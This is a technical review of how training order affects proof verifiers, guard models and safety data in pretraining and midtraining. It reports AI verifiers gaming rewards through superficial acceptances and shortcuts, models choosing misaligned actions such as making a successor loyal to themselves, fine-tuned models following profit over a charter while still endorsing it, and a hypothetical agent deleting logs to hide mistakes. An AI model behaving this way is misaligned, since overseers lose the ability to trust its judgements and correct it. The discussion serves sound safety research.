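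Lean then checked the commands in order. Sentences before the first failure were labeled "correct", and the sentence at the failure and all later ones were labeled "incorrect". In one attempt, the model had to show that a suitable number exists above any given bound N, and it proposed 1. Lean rejected the step meant to show that 1 is greater than N.

A command can also fail when the mathematics is sound, for example because it gives the wrong name for a library lemma. A second model therefore read Lean's error message, tried once to fix any pure coding mistake, and sorted the remaining failures into ten types. Six are mathematical, including faulty algebra, missing cases and unjustified assumptions. The other four are errors in the translation into Lean, and the team removed proofs with those errors. This left 10,634 proofs with 152,005 labelled steps. The verifier reads only the sentences,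 not the Lean code.

The verifier trained on these labels beat the one trained on PRM800K, the older human-labelled set, by about 14 points on the team's own test, and it did better on three of four outside tests. However, no run used the same proofs with labels from a language model, so the advantage may come partly from training on full proofs. The team also didn't compare different orders of the error types.

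### Varied proofs and early acceptance

Yang and colleagues put more emphasis on variety. They collected 20,904 proofs, mostly for competition problems, each with a single label of correct or incorrect. Four language models wrote most of the proofs from scratch, by rephrasing a reference proof, or by filling in key steps that the team had hidden. Filling in hidden steps tends to produce small omissions that look like human mistakes.

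Three models labelled each AI-written proof, making five judgements in total, and the team kept the proof only if all five agreed. People then audited the data in slices, each with one source of problems, one writing method and one writer. They checked samples in three rounds, and the required agreement with the models' labels rose from 75% to 80% and then 90%. The team discarded any slice that failed a round. Eighteen of 30 slices passed, with an average agreement of 94.3%. The audits took under 100 hours, while labelling everything by hand would have taken an estimated 1,200 hours or more.

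The team then removed one kind of variety at a time and trained the smallest verifier for the same number of updates. The table shows its accuracy on 238 human-labelled proofs.

| Training data | Share of data kept | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Full set | 100% | 76.8% |
| Fewer writing models | 38.7% | 74.1% |
| Fewer problem sources | 44.0% | 72.9% |
| Fewer writing methods | 32.2% | 69.9% |
| No training | – | 71.6% |

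When trained on proofs from fewer writing methods, the verifier scored 1.7 points below the untrained one, although that gap is within the noise on a test of this size. The reduced sets also contained far fewer proofs, so some of the drop may come from repetition. Still, the result is a reason to be cautious about curricula that introduce one kind of proof at a time, because their early stages may be just as narrow.

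Yang and colleagues also found that their verifiers were too willing to accept proofs at the start of training. Acceptances were short, while rejections took many more words because they had to locate the fault. The reward depended only on the verdict, so a superficial acceptance earned the full reward whenever the proof was sound. A common way of averaging over the words in a response then strengthened the tendency to accept proofs superficially.

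To see why, suppose one response has 100 tokens and another has 900. Under the common method, each response has the same total influence on the update, so each token in the short one counts nine times as much. If every token counts equally instead, the short response has 10% of the influence and the long one has 90%. In the team's experiments, the first method drove the verifier towards almost empty reasoning, while the second led to long and repetitive responses. They settled on a mixture,

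w = 0.6 × 1/(G × L) + 0.4 × 1/T

where w is the weight of each token, G is the number of responses to the same proof, L is the length of the response and T is the total length of all G responses. In the example, the short response now has 34% of the influence and the long one has 66%.

They also used another language model to look for repetition, loops and abrupt conclusions in the verifier's reasoning. A response with these faults earned no reward even if its verdict was right. This filter flagged only 0.6–2.0% of responses in one sample, but without it, training often collapsed within five to ten updates. With both remedies, training was stable for more than 300 updates. The smallest verifier's overall accuracy and its results by error type imply that it went from rejecting about 44% of faulty proofs to rejecting about 57%, while still accepting about 90% of sound ones.

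Early acceptance makes the balance of correct and faulty proofs in the first stage important, because a verifier that accepts everything will earn a high reward if most of those proofs are correct. Such an imbalance could easily arise by accident, since in both collections the origin of a proof often predicts its label. In Lafuente-Mercado and colleagues' data, 94% of the proofs from one large source are correct, while 75% of those from the other, which the team had filtered for difficult problems, are faulty. In Yang and colleagues' data, 89% of the rephrased proofs are correct, but 72% of those with filled-in steps are faulty. Training on either collection one source or method at a time could therefore teach a verifier to accept everything and then to reject everything. Lafuente-Mercado and colleagues avoided this imbalance by repeating examples of the rarer verdict within each source until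 both were equally common.

### From easy proofs to hard ones

An easy-first curriculum is most useful if what a verifier learns from easy proofs also helps with hard ones. In 2024, Zhiqing Sun and colleagues reported that reward models trained on the easier levels of a mathematics test could help choose between solutions to harder problems. Those problems had final answers, however, and later tests with full proofs gave more mixed results.

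Mahdavi and colleagues trained a verifier on about 3,000 human-labelled proofs and tested it on a harder set. Training more than doubled the share of accepted proofs that were correct. The verifier still accepted about 95% of the correct proofs, so it had become better at telling correct proofs from incorrect ones. But most of the correct proofs in the harder set came from Gemini models, so the verifier may have improved partly by recognising their style. On difficult problems with final answers, it became much stricter without becoming much more accurate. It accepted only 17% of the solutions with the right answer, down from 67% before training.

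Lafuente-Mercado and colleagues trained one verifier on the short solutions in PRM800K. On proofs of Olympiad-level problems, it accepted about 79%, although only 30% were correct. Its other scores imply that it accepted roughly three quarters of the faulty proofs. When choosing one proof from 16 attempts at each problem, it picked a correct one 33.2% of the time, hardly better than the 32.4% expected from a random choice. The Lean-trained verifier did only slightly better, at 35.9%.

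Some skill seems to carry over from easier proofs, but not enough to make a verifier reliable on hard ones. A curriculum should therefore include difficult proofs with trustworthy labels, even if the verifier does well in the early stages. The PRM800K solutions also differ from Olympiad proofs in format, so difficulty alone may not explain the poor result.

### Two direct tests with reward models

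The closest direct tests of training order come from reward models, which judge responses so that another model can learn to write better ones. *mR3* (2025) compared six orders of training examples for a model with four billion parameters that learned to give reasons and a verdict in many languages. About half of the 100,000 examples concerned safety, and a small share involved judging whether an answer to a mathematics or coding problem was correct.

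| Training order | Average of seven tests | School mathematics | Toxicity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy to hard | 82.09 | 91.20 | 88.20 |
| English first | 81.71 | 90.56 | 88.72 |
| Random | 81.66 | 90.44 | 88.97 |
| Hard to easy | 81.58 | 90.60 | 88.98 |
| English first, then hard to easy | 81.58 | 90.44 | 88.65 |
| English first, then easy to hard | 80.25 | 87.96 | 88.43 |

Easy-to-hard order had the best average score, and the developers had already chosen it using separate validation data. But it beat random order by only 0.43 points, and results typically varied by about 0.3 points between runs. It also had the lowest score for detecting toxic text, and combining it with an English-first stage gave the worst average of all. Using a weaker model to write the training explanations lowered the average by 3.9 points, so explanation quality mattered much more than the choice between easy-to-hard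 and random order.

*Curriculum-RLAIF* (Lin, Li and colleagues, 2025) found a much larger effect. Its reward models learned from pairs of responses in four equal stages. Each easy pair had one response to a prompt asking for good behaviour and one to a prompt asking for bad behaviour. The two middle stages paired an ordinary response with a deliberately good or bad one. The hard pairs were two ordinary responses, which another model had to rank.

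The team used each reward model to train a second model to write responses. GPT-4o then compared these responses with those of the original model. The table shows how often GPT-4o preferred the trained version of LLaMA-3-8B.

| Order of stages | Harmlessness | Helpfulness | Summaries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy to hard | 93% | 95% | 92% |
| Shuffled stages | 86% | 87% | 85% |
| Hard to easy | 80% | 82% | 81% |

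A smaller model gave the same ranking on all three tasks. These gaps are too large to be explained by the choice of test prompts, but the experiment lacks an important control, a run that mixes individual pairs from all four stages at random. Shuffling the stages still means training on one kind of pair at a time, so we can't tell from the results whether easy-to-hard order is better than ordinary random order or only better than other ways of dividing the data.

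The easy pairs also had more reliable labels. When Lin and colleagues tested a labelling model on human-ranked summaries, it made more mistakes on the pairs that people found difficult. Starting with easy pairs therefore also meant starting with more reliable labels, and either could explain the benefit. Neither of these studies measured which errors a proof verifier learns to find.

### An example curriculum for a proof verifier

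Poesia and Goodman order algebra exercises by the tactics they need, which suggests ordering errors for a verifier by the checks needed to find them. Checking a single step comes first because the other checks rely on it. To spot a missing case or a misused theorem, the verifier also has to keep track of what the proof has assumed. Neither depends on the other, so they can share a stage. False lemmas come next, because a false lemma may have a faulty proof containing any of the earlier errors. This dependency is weaker, since a single counterexample can also expose a false lemma.

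The table shows a curriculum of 9,600 proofs in four equal stages. Each stage also includes 1,200 sound proofs.

| Stage | New faulty proofs | Older error types replayed |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,200 with wrong steps | None |
| 2 | 480 with missing cases, 480 with misused theorems | 240 with wrong steps |
| 3 | 960 with false lemmas | 80 of each earlier type |
| 4 | None | 300 of each type |

In stages 2 and 3, replayed errors make up a fifth of the faulty proofs. *Reasoning Depth and Environment Complexity* (2026) used a similar share when it trained models on logic problems in stages. Replay mainly helped with easier or earlier material. A uniform mix did better overall than either easy-to-hard or hard-to-easy order. That is a reason to end with a mixed stage, but also to doubt that the earlier stages will help.

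Before choosing the training order, a developer should test the untrained verifier on each type of error. If it already finds missing cases more easily than wrong steps, the proposed graph may not describe how the model works. *AdaCuRL* (2025) found that estimating difficulty with the model being trained worked better than using a stronger model's estimates, although the model was being trained to solve problems, not to verify solutions.

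The evidence for each choice varies.

| Choice | Status | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Label individual steps with Lean's help | Measured on verifiers | Better results than PRM800K, though the proofs also differed |
| Mix sources, writers and writing methods in every stage | Measured on verifiers | Accuracy fell when Yang and colleagues removed variety, but they didn't test its timing |
| Limit the influence of short acceptances and filter out broken reasoning | Measured on verifiers | More stable training in Yang and colleagues' experiments |
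| Keep sound and faulty proofs equal in every stage | Conjecture | Should prevent rewards for accepting or rejecting everything |
| Order errors by the checks they require | Conjecture | Poesia and Goodman's order sped up learning for a prover, but only in beginners' algebra |
| Test difficulty on the model being trained | Carried over from problem-solving models | *AdaCuRL* |
| Replay older errors | Carried over from problem-solving models | *Reasoning Depth and Environment Complexity* |
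| End with a mixed stage | Conjecture | Uniform mixing worked well for problem-solving models, but as a full schedule |

To test whether the order matters, a developer could train a second verifier on the same 9,600 proofs in shuffled order, with the same labels and number of updates. Each version would need several runs. Experts should count how many errors of each type the verifiers find and how many sound proofs they reject, because one verifier could be better at spotting false lemmas but worse at spotting wrong steps, even if both have similar overall accuracy.

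## When safety data enters a model's training

A developer can order mathematical errors by the checks they require because mathematicians broadly agree on what makes a step valid. Safety rules leave more room for disagreement. Suppose someone asks which cleaning products are dangerous to mix. The answer could help a parent store them safely or help someone make a toxic gas, so the right verdict depends on the rule the model has to apply.

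Guard models, which screen users' requests and other models' responses for harm, can follow different rules even when they are trained on the same data. In *GuardReasoner*, Liu, Gao and colleagues (2025) describe two versions of a guard model from Nvidia. The defensive version treats examples labelled "Needs Caution" as harmful, while the permissive version treats them as harmless.

An easy-to-hard order is difficult to define for safety data. A case may be hard because it takes careful reasoning or because people disagree about the rule. In a disputed case, extra training may only teach the model one labeller's opinion. Unlike a proved lemma, a label can also become wrong when the rules change.

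### Does a model need to see harmful text?

A model may also need to know harmful material to recognise it. *Deep Ignorance* (2025) found that removing text related to biological threats from pretraining kept models ignorant of the subject, even after attempts to tamper with them. But after safety training, models trained without toxic text were sometimes easier to attack than models trained with it. One proposed explanation is that a model has to understand harmful behaviour to resist it.

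Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Pretraining*, compared filtering with adding good examples. They pretrained 6.9-billion-parameter models on different text about AI, then had them choose between two actions in thousands of scenarios. In one scenario, the model designs its successor and can make it loyal to the developers' goals or to the model's own.

The model trained on ordinary text chose the misaligned action 45% of the time. Filtering out most discussion of AI lowered this to 31%, and adding documents about well-behaved AIs to the ordinary text lowered it to 9%. Many of the added documents describe an AI that considers a harmful action and rejects it. On questions with no matching documents, the added text still lowered the rate from 40% to 6%.

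Another model was trained on extra documents about badly behaved AIs. It chose the misaligned action slightly more often at first, 51% of the time. But after post-training, the fine-tuning that follows pretraining, it was less misaligned than the model trained on ordinary text. Early training on these documents may have made bad behaviour easier to correct later. However, these tests measure which action a model picks for itself, not how well it judges another system.

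### Starting after 0%, 20% or 60% of pretraining

In *When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?*, Sam, Goyal and colleagues (2026) tested the timing directly. They pretrained models with 1.7 billion parameters on 600 billion tokens each. One model received safety data from the start. Two others trained only on text rated safe for the first 20% or 60% of pretraining, and then received the safety data too. A fourth trained on safe text throughout.

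The safety data came from *Safety Pretraining* (2025), which had used it from the start of pretraining. That approach cut attack success, the share of harmful requests that a model complies with, from 38.8% to 8.4% on standard tests. The data has three parts:

- **Rephrased text.** Another model rewrites harmful passages to keep the useful facts and explain the dangers.
- **Refusals.** The most harmful passages become conversations in which an assistant declines a request and gives its reasons.
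- **Harm flags.** A special marker appears at random points in harmful text, with a 5% chance at each token. The model learns to predict the marker when the text is harmful.

The flags allow the model to be used to roughly assess its own writing. The SafeBeam method keeps ten possible continuations of a response and repeatedly discards the half in which a flag is most likely to come next. Under ordinary decoding, the model picks each token at random from the ten most likely, with more weight on the likelier ones.

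Sam and colleagues tested the models after pretraining, after instruction tuning that included safety examples, and after one further pass through a set of school mathematics problems. The problems contain nothing harmful, but such training can make a model forget safe behaviour. They also attacked the models with a program that searches for a string of characters that makes the model comply with a harmful request. The table shows which start times gave the lowest attack success.

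| Test | Ordinary decoding | SafeBeam |
|---|---|---|
| After pretraining | 20% or 60% | 0% |
| After instruction tuning | 20% or 60% | 0% |
| After further training on mathematics | 20% | 0% |
| With optimised attack strings | No clear difference | 20% or 60% |

The differences were clearest after the mathematics training, when introducing safety data at 0% also did well under ordinary decoding. The model that had seen only safe text was the least safe after pretraining. This fits the idea that a model needs to know about harm, but that model had also seen no refusals, so the lack of either harmful text or refusals could be responsible.

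Adding safety data early did not make the models less capable. Average scores on seven tests of knowledge and reasoning were 37.2% when safety data entered at the start of training, 36.7% when it entered 20% of the way through, 35.6% at 60%, and 36.1% with no safety data. Starting earlier slightly reduced refusals of harmless requests under ordinary decoding but slightly increased them with SafeBeam.

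Sam and colleagues then trained linear probes on the model's internal activations to tell safe passages from harmful ones. They scored the probes by AUC, the probability that a probe gives a random harmful passage a higher harm score than a random safe one. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect probe gives 1. Introducing safety data earlier in training led to higher scores, especially with harm flags, but the base models' final-layer scores all fell between roughly 0.78 and 0.82.

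The probe results are the most relevant part of the study for a model that has to judge, since they concern whether a model can distinguish harmful text rather than whether it refuses to write it. But the effect is small, and another language model, GPT-4o-mini, supplied the labels. A probe can also detect information that the model doesn't use when it gives a verdict.

### Timing or amount?

An earlier start also means more safety data. It was part of the mix for 600 billion tokens of training with a start at 0%, 480 billion at 20% and 240 billion at 60%. SafeBeam may therefore have worked best with a start at 0% because the model had 2.5 times as much practice at predicting the harm flag as with a start at 60%. Sam and colleagues acknowledge that the amounts differ, and their experiment doesn't separate the effect of the amount of data from the effect of its timing.

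Under ordinary decoding, the models that started at 20% or 60% did better than the one that started at 0%, despite seeing less safety data. This is better evidence for timing only if more safety data always helps. *Preventing Catastrophic Forgetting* (2025) found that too many safety examples can make a model reject harmless requests. *Aligned Data Can Induce Misalignment via Context Confusion* (2026) mixed between 500 and 4,000 safety examples into fine-tuning data, and misaligned behaviour didn't fall steadily as the number rose. Both studies concern fine-tuning, but a moderate amount of safety data might also work best in pretraining, regardless of when the model sees it.

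Chance is another possible explanation. The error bars for ordinary decoding come from sampling each model's responses five times, so they don't show how much the results would change if Sam and colleagues repeated the pretraining. Each run used 32 GPUs for almost a week.

Every schedule that included safety data also kept it until the end, so the experiment compares longer and shorter periods of exposure, not early data with late data. A cleaner test would give each model the same 120 billion tokens from the mix with safety data, but in the first, middle or last fifth of the run. Another model could see them spread evenly throughout.

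Tice and colleagues came closer to this design. They gave two models the same 500 million tokens of documents about well-behaved AIs. One model saw them spread over the last 9% of base training, and the other saw them only in the last 1%. The later placement reduced misaligned choices more before post-training, but there was no clear trend afterward. Concentration differed as well as timing, since the documents made up about 1% of the text in the longer period and half in the shorter one.

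A third model saw such documents throughout pretraining. After post-training, it chose the misaligned action 13.2% of the time, compared with 15.2% for the model that saw them only in the last 1%. Late placement achieved almost the same result with about a tenth of the data. Bergsma and colleagues' work on optimisers suggests this may be because recent updates can affect the model more strongly. *Alignment midtraining for animals* (2026), which added documents about compassion after pretraining, warns that its results may partly reflect this effect.

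### Safety data between pretraining and post-training

Several recent studies add safety data during midtraining, a stage between pretraining and post-training. In *Safety Mid-Training*, Zhao, Jiang and colleagues (2026) had a base model write a short document about each of 185,000 safety and general prompts, setting out the goal, the relevant facts and the possible consequences of answering. The model then wrote out its reasoning and an answer, and another model filtered the results. Training on this material lowered average attack success from 25–34% to 5–8% in three models. Much of the benefit remained after later training on general data alone.

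The midtrained models also had lower attack success than models that received safety data only in post-training. But Zhao and colleagues' method changes both the form of the data and when it enters training, so the comparison doesn't isolate the value of teaching safety earlier.

In *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining*, Baines, Bostock and colleagues (2026) found that later examples can easily override midtraining. They invented a world in which a model assigns trading ships, and wrote a charter of seven rules for it to follow. They trained the model on 190 million tokens about the charter, then on 8,192 examples in which following the charter and maximising profit led to the same choice. When the two later conflicted, the model followed the charter 90% of the time. Replacing 164 of the examples with ones that favoured profit lowered this to 13%.

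Those 164 examples were the only ones in fine-tuning that showed which goal should take priority, so their content may matter as much as their timing. Baines and colleagues did not reverse the stages to test this. They showed that the change was hard to spot in conversation, because the model still recited and endorsed the charter about as often as before. They compare this with a reward-seeking model that also seemed normal in chat.

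The benefit of midtraining also carried over only partly to rules that fine-tuning left out. When the fine-tuning examples covered five of the seven rules, a model midtrained on documents about all seven followed the other two 53% of the time, compared with 19% for a model without that midtraining. In a smaller model, the figures were 37% and 26%. The benefit shrank when the midtraining documents described those two rules without examples of anyone following them.

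Few studies swap the order of two safety stages. One exception is *Explaining and Breaking the Safety-Helpfulness Ceiling via Preference Dimensional Expansion* (2026), which trained a model for harmlessness and helpfulness in both orders. The model averaged 86.25% on the two goals with harmlessness first and 82.09% with helpfulness first. The paper treats these scores as comparable and concludes that its method is robust to order.

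Developers can also avoid the choice by training for safety and general ability in parallel. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes filtering sexual content and sensitive personal data out of the pretraining text, then training separate copies of the model for safety and for general ability. The final model learns from both copies.

### How developers train guard models in stages

Guard models provide more direct evidence about judging harm. Many of them are safety reasoners, meaning they learn to give reasons for their verdicts. A common recipe trains them first on worked examples of reasoning, then on cases near the boundary between safe and unsafe. *Safety Through Reasoning* (2025) uses this order and finds boundary cases by looking for disagreement between models.

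Liu, Gao and colleagues used a similar method for GuardReasoner. They gave GPT-4o about 127,000 examples with their correct labels, and it wrote reasoning to support each label. They trained the guard model on this reasoning, then had it judge each example several times. Examples that it judged correctly only some of the time went into a second stage, which trained the model to prefer its correct responses to its incorrect ones. Three other versions of the model, trained on different parts of the data, supplied more of these examples.

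In the second stage, each example had the weight

α = 1 + Norm(k_wrong − k_right, 0.2)

where k_wrong and k_right count the wrong and right verdicts, and Norm scales the difference to lie between −0.2 and 0.2. The hardest examples could therefore count up to 1.5 times as much as the easiest.

*DT-Guard* (Liu, Miao and colleagues, 2026) splits hard cases into two groups. After initial training, the model judged each example three times. If it was wrong every time, it was then trained on a written explanation of the right verdict. If it was right once or twice, a later stage trained it to prefer its correct responses. Three attempts give only a rough measure of difficulty, because an example that the model judges correctly half the time has a one-in-eight chance of being misjudged all three times.

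*PlanGuard* (2026) applies staged training to multi-step plans written by AI agents that act in physical settings. Its guard model first trains on the task itself, then learns from a stronger model, and finally gets extra training on hard cases.

The table shows the results after each stage. F1 is 2PR/(P + R), where P is the share of the model's alarms that are right and R is the share of harmful cases it catches. If 90% of a guard model's alarms are right and it catches 80% of harmful cases, its F1 is about 85%. The three models' scores come from different tests, so they aren't comparable with one another.

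| Guard model | After first stage | After second stage | After third stage |
|---|---|---|---|
| GuardReasoner, 8 billion parameters | 83.3% | 84.0% | – |
| DT-Guard, 4 billion parameters | 86.0% | 86.4% | 87.8% |
| PlanGuard, 0.8 billion parameters | 79.0% | 81.5% | 82.3% |

PlanGuard's model scored 64.4% before any of this training, so most of its improvement came from the first stage. The later gains suggest that hard cases are useful, but not that they should come last. Each stage adds more training and often a new method, and none of these comparisons includes a model trained on the same examples in reverse or mixed order.

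Some of the order is unavoidable, because developers need a partly trained model to find out which cases it gets wrong. But they could then train a fresh model on the easy and hard examples in shuffled order. *ProGuard* (2025) tested whether a guard model that handles both images and text needs supervised fine-tuning before reinforcement learning. Reinforcement learning alone did better on some tasks, and adding fine-tuning first did better on others.

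The form of the training examples can matter more than an extra training stage. DT-Guard gives its verdicts without written reasoning, to save time. Adding reasoning to every training example lowered its score from 85.6% to 82.8%, while adding it to all borderline cases and half of the others raised the score to 86.0%. *AdaGuard* (2026) has a similar mode that teaches the guard model to write out its reasoning only for rules that are difficult to apply.

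### Disputed labels and hard cases

Some of a guard model's apparent mistakes are cases with disputed labels, just as some of a verifier's are wrongly labelled proofs. Liu, Gao and colleagues had three people relabel test examples where GuardReasoner's verdict differed from the official label. With the new labels, GuardReasoner's F1 score for harmful requests rose from 81.1% to 89.9%. The second training stage had raised that score by only 0.7 points.

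The size of this correction is probably misleading. The reviewers saw GuardReasoner's verdicts and explanations and reviewed only the examples it had supposedly got wrong, so their changes were likely to favour it. With the new labels, the score of another guard model, LLaMA Guard 3, rose by less than a point. Still, disputed labels could easily hide the effect of training order.

Liu, Miao and colleagues tried to deal with disputed labels before training. They had a language model relabel every example and make three more attempts whenever its label differed from the original. If these attempts agreed on a new label, an expert checked it. If they disagreed, the example was labelled "Borderline". Borderline examples made up 5.5% of the final 811,897. This prevents the guard model from learning a confident verdict on an unclear case, but a language model's inconsistency is only a rough guide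 to whether people disagree.

### Judging another model's conduct

Most of the timing studies measured how a model behaves rather than how well it judges. Refusing every request would give a model an attack success rate of 0%, but flagging every action would make it useless as a judge. A model could also learn to refuse requests for malicious code without learning to notice when an agent deletes a log to hide its mistakes. Sam and colleagues caution that their method would probably need more work to cover agent behavior that depends on context.

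*Beyond Safe Data* (2026) makes judging part of pretraining. It regularly inserts short comments on whether the preceding text is safe, and the model learns to write them. This made models with 1.7 billion parameters more accurate in their safety judgements and more resistant to attacks. The result suggests that a model can start learning to judge during pretraining, but it doesn't show that starting early is better than starting later with the same number of examples.

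The evidence that a staged order improves judgement is mixed. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) compared a staged curriculum with ordinary preference training on three models that already had safety training. With the curriculum, the share of response pairs that the models ranked correctly was 1.3 to 2.3 points higher. *Behavioral Inference at Scale* (2025) is closer to judging conduct, because its model has to infer a character's motivations and beliefs from its behaviour. Starting with pairs of opposite moral outlooks and building up to 36 profiles worked no better than training on all the profiles from the start.

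The timing studies may be most useful for showing how to test a judge of conduct. A developer might teach a judge a full set of rules and later fine-tune it on logs from one company's agents. If a few of those logs are labelled acceptable even though the agent broke a rule to finish its task, the judge could start to excuse violations while still explaining the rule correctly. Baines and colleagues' results suggest that asking the judge about its rules wouldn't reveal the change. The developer would have to test it on logs where finishing the task conflicts with following the rule.

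## How training order leaves errors a verifier cannot see

A judge of conduct can state a rule and still excuse violations of it. A proof verifier can have a similar gap between stating a rule and applying it, and the gap can grow when the verifier labels its successor's training data. Whether an error survives this labelling depends on how often the verifier catches it at that stage, and so on what the verifier has trained on so far.

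### Sixty-four checks of one proof

When Shao and colleagues used DeepSeekMath-V2 to search for proofs of the hardest problems, they stopped refining a proof once it passed 64 verification attempts. They don't state how many analyses their labelling rule uses, so the calculation below assumes 64.

Suppose a proof gets the label "correct" when none of 64 independent checks finds a fault. If each check finds a particular fault with probability q, the faulty proof slips through with probability

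(1 − q)^64

If each check catches a fault 10% of the time, the chance that the fault passes 64 independent checks is 0.9^64, or about 0.1%. If each check catches a fault only 0.1% of the time, that chance is 0.999^64, or about 94%. Running more checks therefore helps far more with the first fault than with the second.

| Chance that one check finds the fault | Missed by 64 checks | Missed by 128 checks | Missed by 640 checks |
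|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.12% | 0.0001% | practically 0% |
| 1% | 53% | 28% | 0.16% |
| 0.1% | 94% | 88% | 53% |

Getting the miss rate down to 0.1% takes 66 checks for the first fault and about 6,900 for the last.

Shao and colleagues' rule is more careful than this, because it leaves some proofs unlabelled. Suppose it needs two confirmed reports to label a proof faulty, and that every true report is confirmed. Of 1,000 proofs with the 0.1% fault, about 938 would be labelled "correct", 60 would get no automatic label and two would be labelled "faulty". The next verifier would therefore learn to accept almost every labelled example of this fault. If it then became even less likely to catch the fault, the following round of labels would be slightly worse again.

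The calculation also treats checks by a single model as independent. If they are not, the average catch rate is not enough to predict how much repeated checking will help. For example, a verifier might catch a kind of fault in 10% of checks because it always notices the fault in one proof out of ten and never in the other nine. Sixty-four checks of each proof would then miss 90% of the faulty proofs instead of 0.1%.

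### Why an audit can miss a rare error

Suppose that 10,000 proofs are labeled "correct", but 50 of them omit a case in a way the verifier never detects. If all the other labels are right, 99.5% of the labels are accurate. An audit of 200 random proofs has about a 37% chance of including none of the 50. Even if the audit includes one and the auditor spots the fault, it will look like a single mistake in otherwise accurate data. But the next verifier could still learn from these labels to pass this kind of omission every time.

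Auditing data in slices, as Yang and colleagues did, makes an error typical of one writer easier to notice, because it is common in that writer's slices. An error spread thinly across all the slices is harder to notice. Yang and colleagues calculate, with 90% confidence, that the labels in a slice that only just passes their audit agree with people's more than 79.1% of the time. They consider this good enough for large-scale training. It may be if the wrong labels are scattered at random, but if the wrong labels all concern one kind of error, the same agreement rate could conceal a blind spot.

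A random audit would need to cover about 600 proofs to have a 95% chance of including at least one of the 50. Planting known errors is more efficient, because the auditors can choose how many of each kind to include.

### Shortcuts that grow early

Training by reward can strengthen a habit that the reward never targeted. Soubki, Tan and Cranmer (2026), in *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training*, describe this with the Price equation, which biologists use to track how a trait changes from one generation to the next. For a trait that can be read directly from a model's response, the change in its average level after one update is

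ΔT = Cov(ω, s)

Here s is 1 if a response shows the trait and 0 if not, and ω is the response's probability after the update divided by its probability before. Suppose 20% of a verifier's responses use a shortcut, and an update multiplies the probability of those responses by 1.2 and that of the others by 0.95. The covariance of s and ω is 0.04, so the share of responses using the shortcut rises to 24%. This can happen even if the shortcut didn't contribute to the reward and was only more common in the rewarded responses.

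Soubki and colleagues first tested the idea in an artificial setting with 512 prompts and 16 possible responses to each. The reward depended only on a hidden measure of quality. Under the same reward, a trait positively correlated with quality became more common and a negatively correlated one became rarer. They then trained a model with half a billion parameters on multiple-choice arithmetic in which the prompt suggested an answer, and based the reward only on whether the model's answer was correct. The equation closely tracked how much wrong suggestions influenced the model during training. These models solved problems rather than judging proofs.

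Training order can create a temporary correlation between a proof's topic and whether it is correct. Mahdavi and colleagues' rule of rejecting every proof about triangles worked fairly well on their data, where models often got geometry wrong. If the first stage of a verifier's training consisted of such proofs, it would earn a lot of reward by rejecting them unread. Later proofs could correct this habit, but only if the verifier still sometimes accepted a geometry proof. Once it rejects them 99% of the time, only about 8% of groups of eight responses to a sound geometry proof will include an acceptance for it to learn from.

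*Toy models of initialisation effects on RL dynamics*, a post on the research group Geodesic's work, calls a related pattern "rich-get-richer dynamics". *From Optimal Policies to Individual Differences* (2026) describes the reverse pattern, the "hot stove effect", which is a tendency to neglect an option after one bad early outcome. A verifier whose first attempts at locating faults are clumsy and earn no reward might stop trying to locate them before it gets any good at it. The clearest case in a real proof verifier is the early bias towards short acceptances that Yang and colleagues had to correct.

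A developer can guard against this by including exceptions to obvious shortcuts, starting in the first stage, such as sound geometry proofs and faulty algebra proofs in the same style. Soubki and colleagues also recommend measuring traits that the reward doesn't target throughout training. For a verifier, this could mean regularly checking how often its verdict changes when only the layout of a proof changes.

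### Forgotten errors and stronger writers

Forgetting is more harmful when a verifier labels its own data. For example, a verifier might start with a 10% chance per check of catching an old kind of error, and that chance might halve each round because new proofs rarely contain such errors.

| Round | Caught per check | Labelled "correct" after 64 checks |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 0.1% |
| 2 | 5% | 4% |
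| 3 | 2.5% | 20% |
| 4 | 1.25% | 45% |

At first the extra checks almost completely hide the loss. By the fourth round, nearly half of the proofs with the old error are mislabeled, and the verifier is learning to accept that error. The rate of decline in this table is invented, because the measurements of forgetting come from provers' retrievers and preference-trained models.

Developers can remedy this by keeping a fixed set of old faulty proofs with expert labels, replaying some in every training round, and testing the verifier on the rest by error type. They should not let the current verifier relabel this set. They could also start each new verifier from the original parameters and train it on a mix of old and new proofs, as Kirchner and colleagues did. This uses more compute, but it prevents a later stage from overwriting an earlier one.

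A verifier may also learn mainly from weak writers and then begin judging strong ones, whose errors are harder to catch. Shao and colleagues got their first proofs from a model that was not built for theorem proving and tended to write short proofs full of errors.

Suppose experts have time to label a few hundred proofs by a strong writer. Training the verifier on these labels before self-labelling begins might raise its chance of catching a subtle fault from 0.1% to 5% per check. The share of proofs with such faults that pass all 64 checks would then fall from 94% to 4%. If the same expert labels arrive after several rounds of self-labelling, the verifier will already have trained on many wrong labels, and the expert labels will have to counteract them. This is one of the clearest reasons to expect training order to matter, because in self-labelling, unlike training with fixed labels, the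 label a proof gets can depend on when the verifier sees it. Nobody has measured the gain from early expert labels in a verifier.

### Verifiers with a shared history

Using several verifiers helps only if they make different mistakes. If two verifiers each miss 20% of faulty proofs and their errors are independent, 4% of faulty proofs get past both. If they miss the same proofs, 20% get past both, and the second verifier catches nothing the first one missed.

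We can use Yang and colleagues' data to estimate how often three models make the same mistakes. Five judgements had to agree on each AI-written proof, three from DeepSeek-R1 and one each from GPT-5-mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash. On the team's own test, GPT-5-mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash were each right about 75% of the time. If all five judgements had that accuracy and were independent, they would all be right 24% of the time (0.75^5) and all be wrong 0.1% of the time (0.25^5), so about 0.4% of the unanimous labels would be wrong.

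People disagreed with 5.7% of the unanimous labels in the slices that passed the audit, about 14 times as many as independent errors would produce. Twelve other slices failed, so the rate across all slices must be higher. Some of the disagreements may be human mistakes, and the models' accuracy may differ between the test and the training proofs. Even so, the gap is too large for independent errors to explain, so some proofs mislead all three models.

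DeepSeek-R1 and the other two judges also wrote many of the proofs, and Yang and colleagues' verifiers started from Qwen models that had learned from DeepSeek-R1's outputs. The largest verifier still scored 82.4% on the human-labelled test, well above GPT-5-mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash, so it did more than copy the judges. But we can't tell from overall accuracy which of the judges' shared mistakes it kept.

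*Subliminal Reinforcement Learning* (2026) found that a model trained on a judge's scores can also pick up the judge's hidden traits, even though nobody meant to reward them. In one set of runs with a Llama model, the transfer was positive in 40 of 42 combinations. If one judge scores the training of several verifiers, they may therefore come to share hidden traits as well as labels.

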